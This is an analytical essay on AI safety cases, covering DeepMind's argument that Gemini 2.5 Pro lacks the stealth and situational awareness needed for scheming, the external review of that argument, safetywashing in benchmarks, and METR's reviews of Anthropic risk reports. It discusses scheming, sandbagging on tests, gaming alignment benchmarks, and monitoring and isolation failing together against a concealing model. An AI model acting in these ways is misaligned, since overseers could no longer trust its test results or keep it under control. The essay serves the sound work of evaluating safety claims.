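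### A model with no stated use

The safety case for the triage tool began with a specific use. The developer of a general-purpose model either has no specific use to name in the top claim or has thousands. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that people can say what counts as safe only for a whole system in a particular setting, and must derive the model's requirements from that. The hospital knew its patients and nurses, so it could work out that its tool could acceptably miss up to 10% of emergencies. A developer who knows neither has no such limit to test the model against.

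Dobbe also argues that general models are subject to the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no physical limit like this, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. When something goes wrong, they often add another layer of software instead of redesigning the system. Selling one model as the basis for many products makes this worse, because it separates the programmers from the doctors or engineers who understand how people will use the model. For safety-critical work, Dobbe would often prefer a simpler model built for the purpose.

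Dobbe's argument defeats the unqualified claim that a general-purpose model is safe, but it does not rule out using such a model in a safe system. The hospital could use a chatbot as its triage tool, test it on its own patients, keep the nurses and write much the same safety case. The evidence would be harder to get, since the chatbot's answers may vary with the wording of a question and its developer may update it without warning. Dobbe calls general-purpose systems fundamentally unsafe only "in some ways", and accepts that people may be able to design a system so that a model's unsafe outputs do not lead to harm.

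Khlaaf proposes solving this problem by defining the operating conditions first. Her framework borrows the operational design domain from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The assessor would specify the application, the people involved and how they interact with the system, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets an attacker might want. A general model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

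This is how the hospital should proceed, and it makes the work manageable because only the intended uses have to be assessed. But that still requires many assessments. Khlaaf's list of applications has 17 broad fields, from conservation to defence, and within health alone a chatbot might sort patients, check doses, explain a diagnosis or write a discharge letter.

Her approach also works only if people stay within the stated use. A hospital can build a triage program that refuses other questions. The developer of a public chatbot can write "not for medical advice" in its terms, but people will ask about their chest pain anyway. A developer that can foresee this should include it in its assessment. A model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer has specified operating conditions.

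### Arguing that a model is not capable of severe harm

Developers of the most capable models usually start with a few severe harms, such as a large cyberattack, rather than with a particular use. They work out what abilities a model would need to cause those harms, then test the model for those abilities. If the model lacks them, the developer argues that it cannot cause the harm; otherwise, the developer has to argue that safeguards are good enough.

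This partly answers Dobbe. If a model cannot carry out an attack, it cannot do so in a hospital, a bank or anywhere else, so the developer does not have to list every use. But ability depends on more than the model, and a chatbot that fails a task may succeed once somebody gives it extra tools or better instructions. The argument also covers only the harms on the developer's list, so a model that is incapable of causing a catastrophe could still give thousands of patients the wrong dose.

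Google DeepMind published a case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in.
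2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the goals were good, which is much harder. It supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second by testing the model on proxy tasks for the two abilities.

### What outside reviewers found missing

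In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument by the standards of older safety-critical industries. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more clearly than most developers do and for publishing its tests. They also found large gaps, beginning with the top claim.

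DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society does, the developer has to say which harms its case covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind also did not describe the system. Readers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and filters. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people depend on. The hospital's case would have the same problem if it did not say which wards used the tool or whether nurses checked its results.

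The reviewers also looked for a criticality analysis, which assesses how rigorous the evidence has to be given what is at stake, and found none. A carmaker, for example, needs much stronger evidence about the brakes than about the radio. The car industry judges this by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how well somebody could control the situation. In the reviewers' own estimate for DeepMind's case, severity was high by definition, exposure could be high if the model worked on products such as Search or Android, and control was uncertain because the model might get around it. They concluded that the case needed very strong evidence.

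They thought the tests were too weak by that standard. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good at the particular tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm in a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do such harm. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents that did severe damage even though nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital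 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severity. Both events were accidents, and staff might watch more closely for sabotage than for mistakes. But the CrowdStrike update shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. A model with permission to make such changes might need little stealth, which undermines DeepMind's first step.

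Barrett and colleagues judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to approve the model, though they acknowledged that DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They also set out to show that the model was not safe, a method Leveson recommends as a check on authors who want their own case to succeed. Such a review is likely to find many faults. Some of its requirements may also be impossible to meet, since no test of behaviour can prove that a model isn't deliberately underperforming. The missing definitions are a more serious fault because DeepMind could have supplied them without new science. Their absence also supports Khlaaf and West's complaint that AI developers use the term "safety case" loosely.

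### How a more capable model can be less safe

A safety case based on inability gets weaker as the model improves, whereas the case in the triage example gets stronger with a better tool. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make an AI product more useful. For example, an assistant does better work if it understands which computer system it is working in and who will read its output. DeepMind's engineers will therefore be trying to build the abilities that its safety case relies on the model not having.

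Greater capability can reduce one risk while increasing another. Suppose a hospital's AI agent harms 10 patients a year by mistake, and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of evading its controls and harming 1,000 patients. The expected harm is 10 + 1 = 11 patients a year. A more capable version makes half as many mistakes, but its chance of evading the controls rises to 1 in 100. The expected harm is now 5 + 10 = 15 patients a year. The hospital would see fewer injuries in most years, even though the system is more dangerous.

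A case based on inability therefore needs an expiry date, or a test result that would end it. According to the reviewers, DeepMind assumes in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the danger level too. That assumption is reasonable if progress is slow and the gap between the alert threshold and the danger level is wide. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, much as the hospital sets a threshold for each of its indicators.

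### Safetywashing

Safety benchmarks can conceal this problem. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of many language models a single score for general capability, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely safety benchmark results followed that score. Results on many benchmarks followed it closely, including tests of truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, but results on others, such as tests of social bias, did not. More capable models were generally more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help somebody make weapons. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

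A safety test whose scores rise with general capability may still measure something valuable. But a buyer learns little from its result beyond what the general capability score already shows, and the result is poor evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything. It could also mislead a regulator about scheming, because a gain in capability that raises a truthfulness score may also weaken the argument that the model is incapable of severe harm.

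Later results suggest that researchers can measure some safety-related behaviour separately from capability. For example, the hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis does not simply follow accuracy. But separating the two does not make a benchmark trustworthy. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

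### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models, and has had METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI, review parts of them. The first, in 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible" and argued that the estimate also applied to future models within a stated scope.

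A reviewer can agree with a safety claim but reject the argument for it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

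METR changed its mind because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. That absence is a kind of clean record, and it is fairly good evidence here because many people were using the model and a company that had automated a field would have had reason to announce it. It would be much weaker evidence about something a company or a model had reason to hide.

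Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a much longer argument about misalignment. Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. If it did, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The safeguards include automated monitoring, isolation of the models from other systems, and review of the code they write.

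Having several layers of protection is good practice, but one fault can weaken more than one of them. Suppose Anthropic's tests would miss a dangerous model one time in ten, and its monitoring would also miss one time in ten. If the two failed independently, a dangerous model would get past both one time in 100. If both failed in the same cases because of the model's ability to conceal its behaviour, it would get past both one time in ten. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem by listing among its limitations the possibilities that the models are better at acting covertly and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

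Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

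This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The review was still critical, so the veto probably did not soften it much. But if developers can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones may look better on average than the full set. Barrett and colleagues did not depend on such access, but they could examine only what DeepMind had made public. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could avoid both problems.

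METR's conclusion also holds only for a short time. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do much harm, that argument weakens as they improve. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its safeguards and on evidence about the models' goals, which METR found less convincing. A developer may not have a strong replacement argument by then. Cotra argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more powerful models would work against human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

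Thresholds set in advance are meant to give warning of this, but people have to agree on when a model has crossed one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the August report, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The hospital can count its patients in danger and compare the result with 2%. A developer whose threshold depends on judgement should say beforehand what evidence would count as crossing it, and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has done so.
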